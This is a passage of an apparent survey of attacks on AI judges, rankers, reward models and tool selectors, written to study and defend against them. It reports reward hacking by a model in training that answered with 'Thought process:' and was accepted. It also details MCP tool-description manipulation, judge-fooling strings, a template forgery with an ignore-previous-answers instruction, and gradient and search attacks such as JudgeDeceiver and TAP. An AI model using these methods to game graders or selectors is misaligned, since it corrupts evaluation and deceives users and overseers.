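Two other papers tested tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. It gives the agent each tool's name and description, but not the tool's inner workings.

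In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had five models choose among six servers with the same function, for eight types of service and ten requests per type. Opening one server's description with "This is the best tool in the world" made the models choose that server every time in almost all settings. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions in four advertising styles, then refine them over several rounds to look less suspicious. On average across styles and services, Gemini-2.5-flash chose the server with the rewritten description for 92% of requests, DeepSeek-V3 for 79%, Qwen3-235B for 74%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 63% and GPT-4o for 22%.

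Wang and colleagues compare these figures with 16.7%, the share each of six servers would get if the model chose evenly. They assumed that share instead of measuring it, and *Advertising to Agents* found a strong effect of list order, which suggests that models don't choose evenly. The GPT-4o results also suggest this. In 23 of its 32 combinations of style and service, the rewritten tool won either all ten requests or none, as if the model settled on one listing regardless of the request. If so, ten requests provide little more evidence than one. The near-perfect record of the "best tool" line across models and services is harder to explain by list position.

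Praise also worked less reliably when it was common. In a small test, six of eight descriptions of a tool that tells the time used one of these tricks. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose a plain description every time, while GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose a manipulated one.

A false statement about a competitor can work better than self-praise. In *MCPXKIT*, a toolkit of attacks on MCP, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a rival to each of four existing tools and ran each test ten times. Rivals described as the best option succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs. Rivals whose descriptions included a claim that the original tool was out of date and an instruction on what to use instead succeeded in 80% to 100%. Because of that instruction, the second kind of description falls partly under the hidden commands discussed earlier, although its text is in plain view.

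### Rewriting product listings

Advertising language did much worse with product rankers. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (*E-GEO*, 2025) collected 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable products and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 test requests, they picked one listing at random, had a language model rewrite it without seeing the request, and counted how many places it moved in the ranking. The rankers were Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

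The simplest rewriting prompt was a one-sentence request for a description that a language model would rank above similar products. The result depended on which model rewrote the description.

| Rewriting model | Average places gained | Worst ranker | Best ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.57 | −0.20 (GPT-5) | +1.12 (Llama) |
| GPT-5 | +0.56 | +0.13 (Gemini) | +0.87 (DeepSeek) |
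| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.36 | +0.15 (Gemini) | +0.75 (Llama) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +0.26 | −0.26 (GPT-5 and Claude) | +1.02 (Llama) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.16 | −0.09 (Gemini) | +0.49 (Llama) |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.03 | −0.27 (Gemini) | +0.44 (Llama) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.36 | −0.49 (Claude) | −0.07 (Llama) |

Even the best rewriters gained only about half a place in a list of ten, and GPT-4o-mini's rewrites did worse than the original listings. Across all the rewrites, the correlation between added length and places gained was approximately zero. GPT-5 shortened listings by about 14 words on average, while GPT-4.1 added about 170 and gained nothing overall. In the BITE experiment, by contrast, all five judges preferred longer answers.

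Bagga and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 fifteen more detailed prompts based on common marketing advice. Only four matched or beat the one-sentence request. A prompt for advertising copy with slogans and a sense of urgency lowered rankings by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranker. A prompt for an authoritative tone, with phrases such as "we guarantee", lowered rankings with all five rankers. In a separate test on 200 requests, extreme superlatives and guarantees lowered rankings by at least two places with every ranker and by more than four with GPT-5 and Claude.

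Superlatives were the most effective kind of praise for a tool. The most likely reason for the difference is that all the rankers in *E-GEO* were told to put listings with manipulative or exaggerated claims near the bottom, and the tool selectors were not. The rankers also compared ten real products described in detail, while the tool selectors had little to go on besides two nearly identical listings. No experiment has separated these two explanations. A general warning may not be enough, because when Wang told five models that some tools were commercial partners, only Claude picked the praised tools noticeably less often.

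Bagga and colleagues had GPT-4.1 repeatedly revise each of the fifteen prompts after reading how that prompt's rewrites had performed with four rankers. Of 75 combinations of prompt and ranker, 63 improved, including most of those with GPT-5 and Claude, which were not used in the tuning. The prompts, which had been very different, became similar. The tuned versions generally name search ranking as the goal and call for a summary at the top, labeled sections, bullet points, typical uses, answers to common questions, and the words shoppers are likely to search for. Nearly all of them also include an instruction to keep to the facts, but most of the original prompts already did.

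The improvement looks large mainly because many of the original prompts did harm. The best tuned prompt gained an average of 0.29 places. Giving the one-sentence request to GPT-5 or Claude instead of GPT-4.1 gained almost twice as much.

### Ordinary marketing or better writing?

Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with the instruction against manipulation in place, gains in rank reflect real improvements in content. One of their examples shows how that could happen. A shopper asks for insoles for hospital work. The original listing advertises 16 hours of comfort, and the rewrite, made without knowledge of the request, adds that the insoles suit nurses. If that is true, the ranker doesn't have to infer it, and the shopper may benefit. But the rewrite also claims that the insoles reduce impact on the knees and lower back, which the original doesn't mention.

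Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites with their originals and gave them an average of 91 out of 100 for faithfulness. All 100 came from one tuned prompt, which gained only 0.12 places on average. The one-sentence request produced the larger gains, but it doesn't tell the rewriter to stay truthful, and the volunteers didn't check its rewrites.

Made-up statistics raised listings by an average of 1.70 places with DeepSeek and 1.75 with Llama, more than any rewriter achieved with the one-sentence request. The listings rose even though both rankers flagged around 60% of them as questionable. The same tactic lowered listings by 3.3 places with GPT-5, 2.2 with Gemini and 1.6 with Claude. The conclusion that gains come from better content therefore fits GPT-5, Gemini and Claude much better than DeepSeek and Llama.

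The experiment also measured only rank, and Bagga and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rank doesn't show that shoppers are better off. A more informative test would compare products that suit a request with products that don't. Clearer descriptions should raise the rank of suitable products and lower the rank of unsuitable ones, while manipulation should raise both.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues helps answer the objection as it applies to the judges. They had a model strip stylistic elements from all the answers before grading. The lead of BITE's answers over the unedited ones fell from 2.2 points to 0.4 on AlpacaEval, and from 2.4 to less than 0.1 on Arena-Hard. Almost all of the gain therefore came from material that could be removed without making the answer score below the original. Some of that material may still have made answers easier to read, and the single rewrite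 for clarity, which gained about a point, may have been a real improvement. The case for the padding edit is weaker, because its instructions are to add redundant sentences and no new information.

Two of Yang and colleagues' edits can add false statements, although the paper describes all the edits as preserving meaning. One, the appeal to authority, adds an invented book citation. The other adds a claim of approval, for example that 80% of previous evaluators gave the answer full marks. GPT-5 rated how closely the edited answers matched the originals in meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gave 0.72 to answers with invented citations and 0.94 to those with claims of approval. Giving extra credit for a citation the judge can't check is a different mistake from giving it for italics, and BITE's overall result combines the two.

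The experiments differ in how far they keep the facts constant while the wording changes.

| Experiment | What changed | Facts held constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, main test | Praise with no checkable content, length evened out | Yes |
| Wang, tools with too small a limit | The same praise, with added length | Yes, but length varies |
| Yang and colleagues | Formatting, tone, padding, invented support | Only for some edits |
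| Wang and colleagues, "best tool" line | One sentence of praise | Yes, apart from the boast |
| Wang and colleagues, advertising styles | Free rewriting, with expert approval requested in one style | No |
| Guo and colleagues, "out of date" claim | A false statement and an instruction | No |
| Bagga and colleagues, one-sentence request | Free rewriting | No |
| Bagga and colleagues, tuned prompts | Rewriting with orders to stay factual | Largely, for the one prompt checked |

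Wang's main test is therefore the best evidence that wording alone can decide a choice. In an open registry, any provider can add the phrase "popular among developers" for free, and the agent in this experiment had no way to tell whether it was true. If only popular tools could carry the phrase, the agent could reasonably have treated it as a sign of quality, because good tools do tend to be popular.

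## Empty answers and meaningless strings that judges accept

A judge given the question "What is 17 plus 25?", the reference answer 42, and a single colon as the student's answer should reject that answer. But in 2025, when researchers gave Llama 3 70B a single colon as the answer to school arithmetic problems, it accepted the colon 89% of the time.

A judge of this kind gives its verdict in one *token*, the word or word fragment that a language model produces in a single step. The model computes a number z for every possible token, and a higher number means a higher probability. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, describe the verdict by the difference

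F = z_No − z_Yes.

The judge accepts when F is negative, and "yes" is then e^(−F) times as probable as "no". The model computes F from the whole prompt, which includes the question, the reference answer and the student's answer. Training on real attempts, both right and wrong, tends to give F the correct sign for such attempts. An answer that is only a colon is not a real attempt, so this training does little to make F positive for it.

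### Ten strings that pass as answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a model they were training began answering questions with little more than "Thought process:" and its judge kept accepting the answers. They then tested ten strings on a range of judges: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from three mathematical collections, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (olympiad-level problems), and two collections on general subjects.

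None of the strings answers anything, so every acceptance is a false positive. The prompt for the general-purpose models even included an instruction to answer "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% (blank space, AIME) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% ("Thought process:", GSM8K) |
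| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% ("Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% ("Solution", MATH) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% (blank space, MATH) |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% ("Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K) |

Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" alone as an answer 67% to 91% of the time, and Llama 3 70B accepted it 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the collection. Zhao and colleagues also write that punctuation such as a colon fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time. In their detailed results, however, a blank space reached that rate, with 35.9% on GSM8K, while the colon reached 24.4%.

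A judge that looks safe on one collection of questions can fail on another. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for more than half of the MATH questions but for none of the 6,000 questions in one of the general collections. Blocking the ten strings wouldn't help much, because similar phrases also work. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million sentences and phrases for ones similar to the English openers, and GPT-4o accepted one match, "Let's do this step by step.", for 50% of GSM8K questions.

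### Why judges accept them

Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fairly few of the meaningless strings and judged ordinary answers well, while the 32- and 72-billion models accepted more of the strings. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with GPT-4o's.

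Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model solves the question itself and compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the student's answer. They sometimes saw Claude 4 do this. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. But on NaturalReasoning, one of the general collections, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the model solving the question itself can't be the whole explanation. Removing the question is also impractical when a judge needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

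If self-solving were the main cause, judges should accept more empty answers to easy questions, which they can solve, than to hard ones. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5-72B do accept more on the easier GSM8K than on AIME. Llama 3 70B and Claude 4 accept more on AIME, which counts against the hypothesis, especially since Claude's behavior first suggested it.

More reasoning made GPT-5 mini much harder to fool in the résumé tests, but it didn't reliably help here. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts, its average rate of accepting empty or meaningless answers on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The same procedure lowered Llama 3 8B's rate on MATH from 85.6% to 42.5%. Reasoning may give some judges more chance to solve the problem themselves.

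### A judge trained to reject them

To build a resistant judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each question step by step and kept only the first sentence, typically a statement that one must find some quantity to solve the problem. They labeled all 20,000 sentences "no", added them to the original set, and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the result, which they call Master-RMs. None of the ten test strings appeared in the added data.

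The 7-billion-parameter version accepted the strings 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% for any single string on any single collection. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.8%, with a maximum of 5.4%. Neither version simply rejected everything, and on 500 ordinary answers the smaller one agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

The added fragments explain only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, built from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on only the original 160,000 answers, already accepted meaningless answers just 1.1% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. It did worst on NaturalReasoning, where it still accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time, and adding the fragments largely fixed this. Gupta and Joshi note in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, that Zhao and colleagues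 tested the new judges only on fixed answers. These tests don't cover a model in training, which can keep trying new answers.

### Strings from the judge's own predictions

AdvJudge-Zero, the program by Li and colleagues, finds strings without a hand-picked list. For each of 50 sample questions, it gives the judge the question and the heading that normally precedes a solution, then takes the 300 tokens the judge rates most likely to come next. It extends these into strings of up to seven tokens, keeping fewer candidates at each step. It then inserts each candidate into the full judging prompt as the entire answer and keeps those that make F negative.

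The resulting strings have low *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 100 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 100 equally likely tokens. The perplexity of these strings ranges from about 1 to 100, while attacks that compute their text from a model's weights often produce strings with perplexities in the millions. A filter for improbable text would therefore miss these low-perplexity strings, and a model in training could plausibly produce them by chance.

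Planted commands work because the judge follows them, but judges also accept many strings that contain no command. Li and colleagues took wrong answers that Qwen3-30B had correctly rejected and replaced each with the single word "Okay," including the comma. The verdict changed to "yes" for 50% to 87% of them, depending on the collection.

For other judges, the strings are harder to distinguish from commands. Some imitate the markers that separate speakers in a chat, or the heading above the reference answer. When the researchers removed every string containing such an imitation or a verdict word, the false-positive rate of Omni-Judge, a specialized grader, fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Omni-Judge was mostly vulnerable to the imitations, while Qwen3-30B also accepted ordinary words.

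In the paper's main result, six general-purpose judges had false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question collection. But a question counts toward this rate if the judge accepts any string in the pool as an answer to it, and the pool for Llama 3.3 70B on MATH held 936 strings. If each string worked on only 1% of questions, independently of the others, at least one of the 936 would still work on 99.99% of questions. The median rate for a single string was 30.3%, which is a better measure of how often one submission would succeed.

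The strings also worked less well when they were appended to a wrong solution than when they replaced it. On average, Omni-Judge accepted 58.1% of the answers with appended strings and Llama 3.2 3B accepted 27.5%, but the Qwen and Gemma judges accepted at most 23%. Master-RM accepted none. When a string was the whole answer, Master-RM accepted at least one string from the pool on 2% to 10% of questions, so its resistance extends well beyond the ten strings but isn't complete.

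Li and colleagues also retrained judges on the strings, and the variety of the strings mattered more than how successful they were. They sorted the strings by structure into nine kinds. When Omni-Judge was trained on ten strings that covered all nine kinds, its false-positive rate on strings from other model families was 4.0%. When it was trained on the ten most successful strings instead, the rate was 98.2%, far worse than without retraining.

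### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Optimized text can also raise the score from a reward model that outputs a number rather than a "yes" token. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) searched for high-scoring text that any person would recognize as meaningless.

In their black-box attack, a second language model writes an ordinary reply to a request, and a fixed table then swaps each token for another, which turns the reply into gibberish. The reward model scores the gibberish, and the second model is trained to raise that score. Without the table, the second model would mostly explore readable text.

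Zhang and colleagues tried two tables. One decodes the attacking model's token numbers with a different model's vocabulary, and the other randomly shuffles a single vocabulary. They tested both on 100 requests, with eight replies to each request, and compared every reply with GPT-5's answer to the same request. The results table gives average scores, with the share of replies that beat GPT-5's answer in brackets.

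| Text | Skywork reward model based on Llama | Skywork reward model based on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1%) |
| Optimized, other model's vocabulary | 33.6 (97.6%) | 16.9 (97.9%) |
| Optimized, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. When the task was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, it scored GPT-5's story at 30.6 and a jumble of programming terms and foreign words at 43.8.

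Reward models are trained on people's comparisons of readable answers. Those ratings constrain the scores of similar text, and the model extrapolates for everything else. The low scores for random tokens show that it doesn't simply reward whatever is unfamiliar. But there are so many possible sequences of 2,048 tokens that even a very small fraction with high scores would be an enormous number of texts. An optimizer can find such a text even though random sampling almost never does, so testing a reward model on random nonsense is a poor way to measure its worst case.

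Testing fragments would not reveal the problem either. In the attack that used another model's vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens of a reply to the Llama-based model scored about 7 on average, well below the scores of GPT-5's answers. The remaining 256 tokens raised the score above 30.

The experiment shows that such texts exist and that scores alone are enough to find them. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them, because the table forced the search out of normal language and Zhang and colleagues dropped the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

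### The constant answer that topped leaderboards

An earlier result sounds similar but has a different cause. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every question. They entered it in three tests that rank chatbots using GPT-4 as the judge.

Constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares each answer with a real one from GPT-4. A pairwise judge always has a better alternative to a useless answer, unlike a judge that only outputs "yes" or "no".

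The constant response that succeeded imitated the judge's own template. It contained an instruction to ignore the preceding answers, then a new question asking for no output, followed by two empty answers. GPT-4 tended to pick the first of these apparently tied answers, which the fake template labeled as the null model's. The text was irrelevant to the questions but not empty, because it combined a planted command with a fake document.

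The forgery won 76.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after the benchmark's correction for length. Adding an optimized prefix raised this to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified chatbot. The version with the prefix won 76.9% before the correction, which raised its rate because the text was short. That version also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best chatbot scored 82.6, and 9.55 out of ten on MT-Bench, where the best scored 8.96. Without the prefix, the forgery won less than 3% of comparisons with Llama 3 models as judges. Zheng and colleagues suggest that those models were too weak at following instructions for the forgery to work on them.

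### Newer judges

Li and colleagues also tested the ten strings from Zhao and colleagues on newer open models. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one string worked.

| Judge | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 55% | 93% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 89% | 98% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% | 83% | 98% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 61% | 92% | 77% |
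| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 68% | 99% | 46% |

These rates are higher than the per-string averages given earlier, but the two measures can't be compared. Within the table, both Qwen3 models did worse than the older Qwen2.5-7B on every collection.

The two studies contradict each other on specialized judges. Zhao and colleagues found that "Thought process:" fooled a judge called General-Verifier on 87% of AIME questions, while Li and colleagues found that none of the ten strings fooled it on any. They disagree about Omni-Judge in the same way. The difference may come from the prompts. Zhao and colleagues used each judge's own prompt, which instructs General-Verifier to reason and Omni-Judge to write a short report, while Li and colleagues read the verdict from the first token.

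There seems to be no published test of all ten strings on the leading models of late 2026. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) checks judges, including Qwen3.6, on a set of strings before they supply rewards in training, and the set includes one of the openers. To qualify as one of its held-out judges, a model had to accept at least one of the strings about 10% of the time. But the set also includes strings that imitate a favorable verdict, so qualifying is weak evidence that a model accepts empty answers.

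*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested how current models judge unfinished replies, which are close to empty answers. The models scored replies from an AI dental hygiene coach, 35 of which broke off before the end. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the unfinished replies an average of 0.27 for following instructions, compared with 0.96 for complete replies. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the unfinished replies slightly higher for completeness than the finished ones, 0.81 to 0.78.

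## How optimizers search for winning text

Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a writer trying to make it prefer an answer could add any of about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens. Nobody can test them all, so every attack needs a way to decide what to try next. The methods available depend on the attacker's access to the selector.

### Replacing tokens with the help of gradients

*Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces JudgeDeceiver, which appends a short string to an answer so that a judge picks that answer over the others. The attacker needs the judge's weights and the judging prompt, which benchmarks often publish. The attacker doesn't see the competing answers, so they use GPT-3.5 to write stand-ins.

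The search looks for a string δ that makes the following loss as small as possible:

L(δ) = −α log P(verdict) − β log P(letter) + λ PPL(δ).

P(verdict) is the probability that the judge writes a whole sentence such as "Output (B) is the better one". P(letter) is the probability of the single token that names the attacker's answer, here "B". PPL(δ) is the string's perplexity, which the attacker wants to keep low so that the string looks less like gibberish. The weights α, β and λ set how much each term counts.

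The string starts as the word "correct" repeated 20 times. The program uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed at each of the 20 positions. The estimate is rough because it assumes the loss changes linearly, and swapping a whole token is a big step, so the program uses it only to shortlist substitutes for each position. It then draws a random batch of single replacements from the shortlists, computes the true loss for each, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from the new string.

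At first the string has to beat only one set of stand-in answers, wherever the attacker's answer appears in the list. When it does, the program adds another set and continues with all the sets together. It stops when the string has beaten the last set, or after 600 rounds.

Shi and colleagues tested JudgeDeceiver on 20 hand-picked questions, each with 50 competing answers from ten models. The judges were OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B, both from 2023. Depending on the judge and the source of the questions, the attacker's answer won 88% to 93% of comparisons, and won in both orders of presentation 79% to 87% of the time. A hand-written sentence of praise won about 10% to 20%. GCG, the general-purpose gradient attack that JudgeDeceiver builds on, won roughly 30% to 40%.

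More detailed tests used a single question with Mistral-7B as judge. Success fell from 97% to 84% without the term for the letter, and to 87% without the term for the sentence. Removing the perplexity term, which makes the string less garbled, raised success only to 98%. The length of the list had a larger effect. A string trained on lists of four answers won at least 98% of the time on lists of up to four, but 79% of the time on lists of five.

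In a revised version of their paper, Shi and colleagues also report successful attacks on search, training with AI feedback and tool selection. An attack on a large tool library needs a second piece of optimized text, because the system must retrieve the tool before the agent can choose it.

JudgeDeceiver did much worse when another group tested it. In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) measured success rates of 22.8% and 24.1% on two 3-billion-parameter judges. Their own gradient attack, which maximizes the gap between the probabilities of the two possible verdicts, reached 31.2% and 32.4%. Random text of the same length changed the verdict in under 2% of cases, and successful strings with their tokens shuffled did so in about 3%, so the strings' effect depended on token order.

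The two studies used different judges and questions, which may explain part of the gap. Maloyan and colleagues may also have tested a weaker method than the one Shi and colleagues published. They describe JudgeDeceiver as a universal template that needs no access to the judge's parameters, but the published method uses those parameters and optimizes a new string for each question.

### Tree search guided by the selector's rankings

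Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) began as a way to bypass chatbots' safety training. In Nimase and colleagues' adaptation for product rankings, one language model writes sales copy, and the ranker's output determines which copy is kept. The attacker only needs to submit product lists and read the resulting order, without access to the ranker's weights.

The writing model, Llama 3.1 8B by default, gets the product's name and description and the list of competitors. It writes three short additions to the description. For each addition, the ranker orders the list twice, with the products shuffled in between, and the product's average position becomes the addition's score. The writing model then gets each addition with its score and writes three new versions of it. At every later level, the writing model rewrites only the five best additions, again into three versions each. The search stops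 when the product ranks first both times, or after five levels. It produces at most 72 additions per product, and the average was 37.

The instructions forbid commands to the ranker and words such as "best" or "rank", but 44% of the winning additions still contained promotional language from the researchers' list. For one blender, the program's final text made two claims that were not in the original description: that its motor outshines the competition, including expensive models from two named brands, and that the blender is backed by a decade of culinary expertise.

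Some of the search's apparent success is luck, as the optimizer's curse predicts. The search reached first place for 61% of the products. When Nimase and colleagues shuffled the lists ten more times and took each product's median position, only 78% of those products still came first.

BITE, the style attack by Yang and colleagues, also learns from scores alone, but it can choose among only eight kinds of edit, whereas TAP's writing model can invent any claim.

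### Training a model to write the instructions

Reinforcement learning takes longer to set up, but the trained model works on new questions without another search. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues used it in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) to optimize the instructions used to generate an answer instead of editing the answer itself.

The system has three models. A small generator reads a question and writes a *preamble*, a set of instructions for the model that will answer. The answering model, whose weights never change, receives the preamble and the question. The judge, Command R+, receives only the question and the answer, and scores the answer from 1 to 10.

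For each training question, the generator writes two preambles, p and p′, which lead to answers with scores R and R′. Training adjusts the generator to reduce

(R − R′ − β[ln(π(p)/π₀(p)) − ln(π(p′)/π₀(p′))])²,

where π(p) is the probability that the generator writes p, and π₀(p) is that probability before training. The expression is zero when the better preamble has gained probability over the worse one in proportion to its lead in score. The number β controls how far the generator may move from its original way of writing. Alazraki and colleagues set it to 0.03, which is very permissive. At that value, a lead of one point calls for making the better preamble about 300 trillion times as probable, relative to the other, as it was before training.

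The researchers used scores on a separate set of questions to decide when to stop training, and chose versions from after 600 or 1,000 steps. The longest run needed at most 128,000 calls to the judge and cost about $500. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) describes an earlier method that looks for one short phrase that raises the score of any answer. It tries every word in a list of 20,000, keeps the one that raises the average score most, and repeats this for the next word. By Alazraki and colleagues' formula, this method would take 40 million calls with 500 training examples.

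On MT-Bench, a set of 160 test questions, the preambles raised the average score from 7.29 to 7.93 for Command R7B, from 7.83 to 8.18 for Command R, and from 8.06 to 8.22 for Llama 3.1 70B. Raina's ready-made phrase raised Llama's score almost as much, to 8.17. The preambles also raised Command R7B's scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points with three judges that were not used in training.

The optimized answers were no better than the ordinary ones. Across the three models, the share of mathematics and reasoning questions with a correct final answer fell from 45.9% to 44.2%. Human experts who didn't know which answers came from the attack gave Command R7B's ordinary answers an average of 6.22 and its optimized answers 6.24. But the judge's average score for that model's mathematics answers rose from 3.43 to 6.51, even though the judge had reference answers to compare them with. Alazraki and colleagues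 suspect that the layout raised the scores, because the optimized answers put their reasoning into separate paragraphs with explanatory headings.

Annotators who knew about the possible attacks marked 14% of the optimized answers as manipulated, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. The preambles, which an inspector who sees only the answers would miss, could look much stranger. Those for the Command models read like outlines for a good answer, but those for Llama kept repeating the same phrases. In a variant where the generator received neither a question nor an instruction, some preambles were apparently meaningless characters, and the answers still scored higher than without them.

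Developers more often use a judge's scores to train the answering model itself, which removes the need for a preamble.

### One rewrite without feedback

The simplest procedure is to rewrite the text once, without a loop. A seller gives a language model a description, asks for a more persuasive version and publishes the first result. Bagga and colleagues prompted their rewriting models this way, with a one-sentence request.

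Nimase and colleagues tested two methods. In the first, called Zero-Shot, a model writes a short persuasive snippet to append to a product description. In the second, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the whole description in one of ten styles, for example with added statistics, quotations or citations, or in an authoritative tone. The style called LLM Guidance also puts a summary for language models at the top, and Content Improvement combines all the styles. The researchers call these rewrites "white-hat", but no human reviewers checked whether the rewrites served buyers.

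### Fifteen methods under the same conditions

GEO-BENCH is the fairest comparison of these approaches for rankings. It covers three gradient attacks (STS, RAF and StealthRank), TAP, Zero-Shot and the ten rewriting styles. Nimase and colleagues took 83 lists of seven to ten items from five existing datasets and used each item as a promotion target, 729 in total. The main ranker, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked ten shuffles of each list before and after the edit, always with the same prompt. Only TAP got feedback from the ranker under that prompt.

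The table gives the normalized rank gain, where 1 means a move from last place to first, with 95% confidence intervals. It leaves out four rewriting styles, including simpler language and more technical terms, that gained at most 0.02.

| Method | Type | Rank gain | Targets moved into first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS | Gradient | 0.013 (0.000 to 0.022) | 0% |
| RAF | Gradient | 0.026 (0.016 to 0.036) | 6% |
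| StealthRank | Gradient | 0.031 (0.012 to 0.051) | 10% |
| Zero-Shot | Single addition | 0.053 (0.043 to 0.064) | 7% |
| LLM Guidance | Single rewrite | 0.079 (0.060 to 0.105) | 15% |
| Authoritative | Single rewrite | 0.083 (0.073 to 0.094) | 9% |
| Statistics | Single rewrite | 0.090 (0.077 to 0.105) | 10% |
| Citations | Single rewrite | 0.098 (0.083 to 0.114) | 12% |
| Quotes | Single rewrite | 0.105 (0.090 to 0.120) | 15% |
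| Content Improvement | Single rewrite | 0.125 (0.091 to 0.157) | 22% |
| TAP | Tree search | 0.179 (0.157 to 0.200) | 24% |

These effects are modest. In a list of ten, TAP gained about 1.6 places on average, Content Improvement 1.1 and StealthRank 0.3. TAP's lead over Content Improvement was not statistically significant once Nimase and colleagues corrected for comparing many pairs of methods.

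The averages weight each dataset equally, although Ragroll supplies 399 of the 729 targets. Weighting every target equally raises RAF from 0.026 to 0.097, which puts it ahead of Zero-Shot and LLM Guidance but still behind TAP and the other five rewrites. The STS figure is the least certain because its program produced usable strings for only 30 targets.

### Why feedback beat access to the weights

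All three gradient attacks had access to the weights of the model they targeted. But a gradient shows how to improve a string only in the context where it is computed, and these attacks computed it with their own prompts around the product list. RAF, for instance, searches for text that makes the model begin its answer with a JSON list, while the ranker's prompt specified a plain numbered list. A peculiar string of tokens may depend on such details, but a claim that a blender outperforms its rivals means the same under either prompt.

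The unfamiliar prompt may be only part of the explanation. Under the same prompt, RAF gained 0.18 on Ragroll but lowered the targets' ranks on two other datasets. The researchers also ran each gradient program only once per target, with fixed settings.

This comparison did not include a gradient attacker who knows the prompt. JudgeDeceiver, which was optimized using the prompt, won around 90% of its comparisons, though in a different task and usually against a single rival. The weights may therefore be very useful to an attacker who also learns the prompt, for example because the operator has published it.

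TAP learned about the prompt indirectly, from which additions worked. With the same writing model, Zero-Shot gained 0.053 and TAP gained 0.179, a difference of 0.125 (0.108 to 0.144). Nimase and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. Feedback probably explains most of it, but the two methods' instructions also differ. TAP's writing model is given the competitors' names, can write a longer text, and is told to use comparisons, social proof and guarantees. Scoring TAP's first proposals without selection would show how much these instructions contribute.

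Neither more computing power nor a stronger writing model explains TAP's success. Its searches took about 300 GPU hours, compared with about 430 for StealthRank and 400 for RAF. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter writing model with a 14-billion-parameter one left TAP's gain almost unchanged, at 0.177. Zero-Shot did no better with that larger model or with GPT-4o-mini, though it did worse with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

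### The same texts on other rankers

Nimase and colleagues then gave the edited texts to three more language models and to a *cross-encoder*, a smaller model that reads the query together with one product at a time and scores that product's relevance.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0.187 | 0.160 | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.129 |
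| Content Improvement | 0.279 | 0.104 | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Quotes | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.071 | −0.103 |
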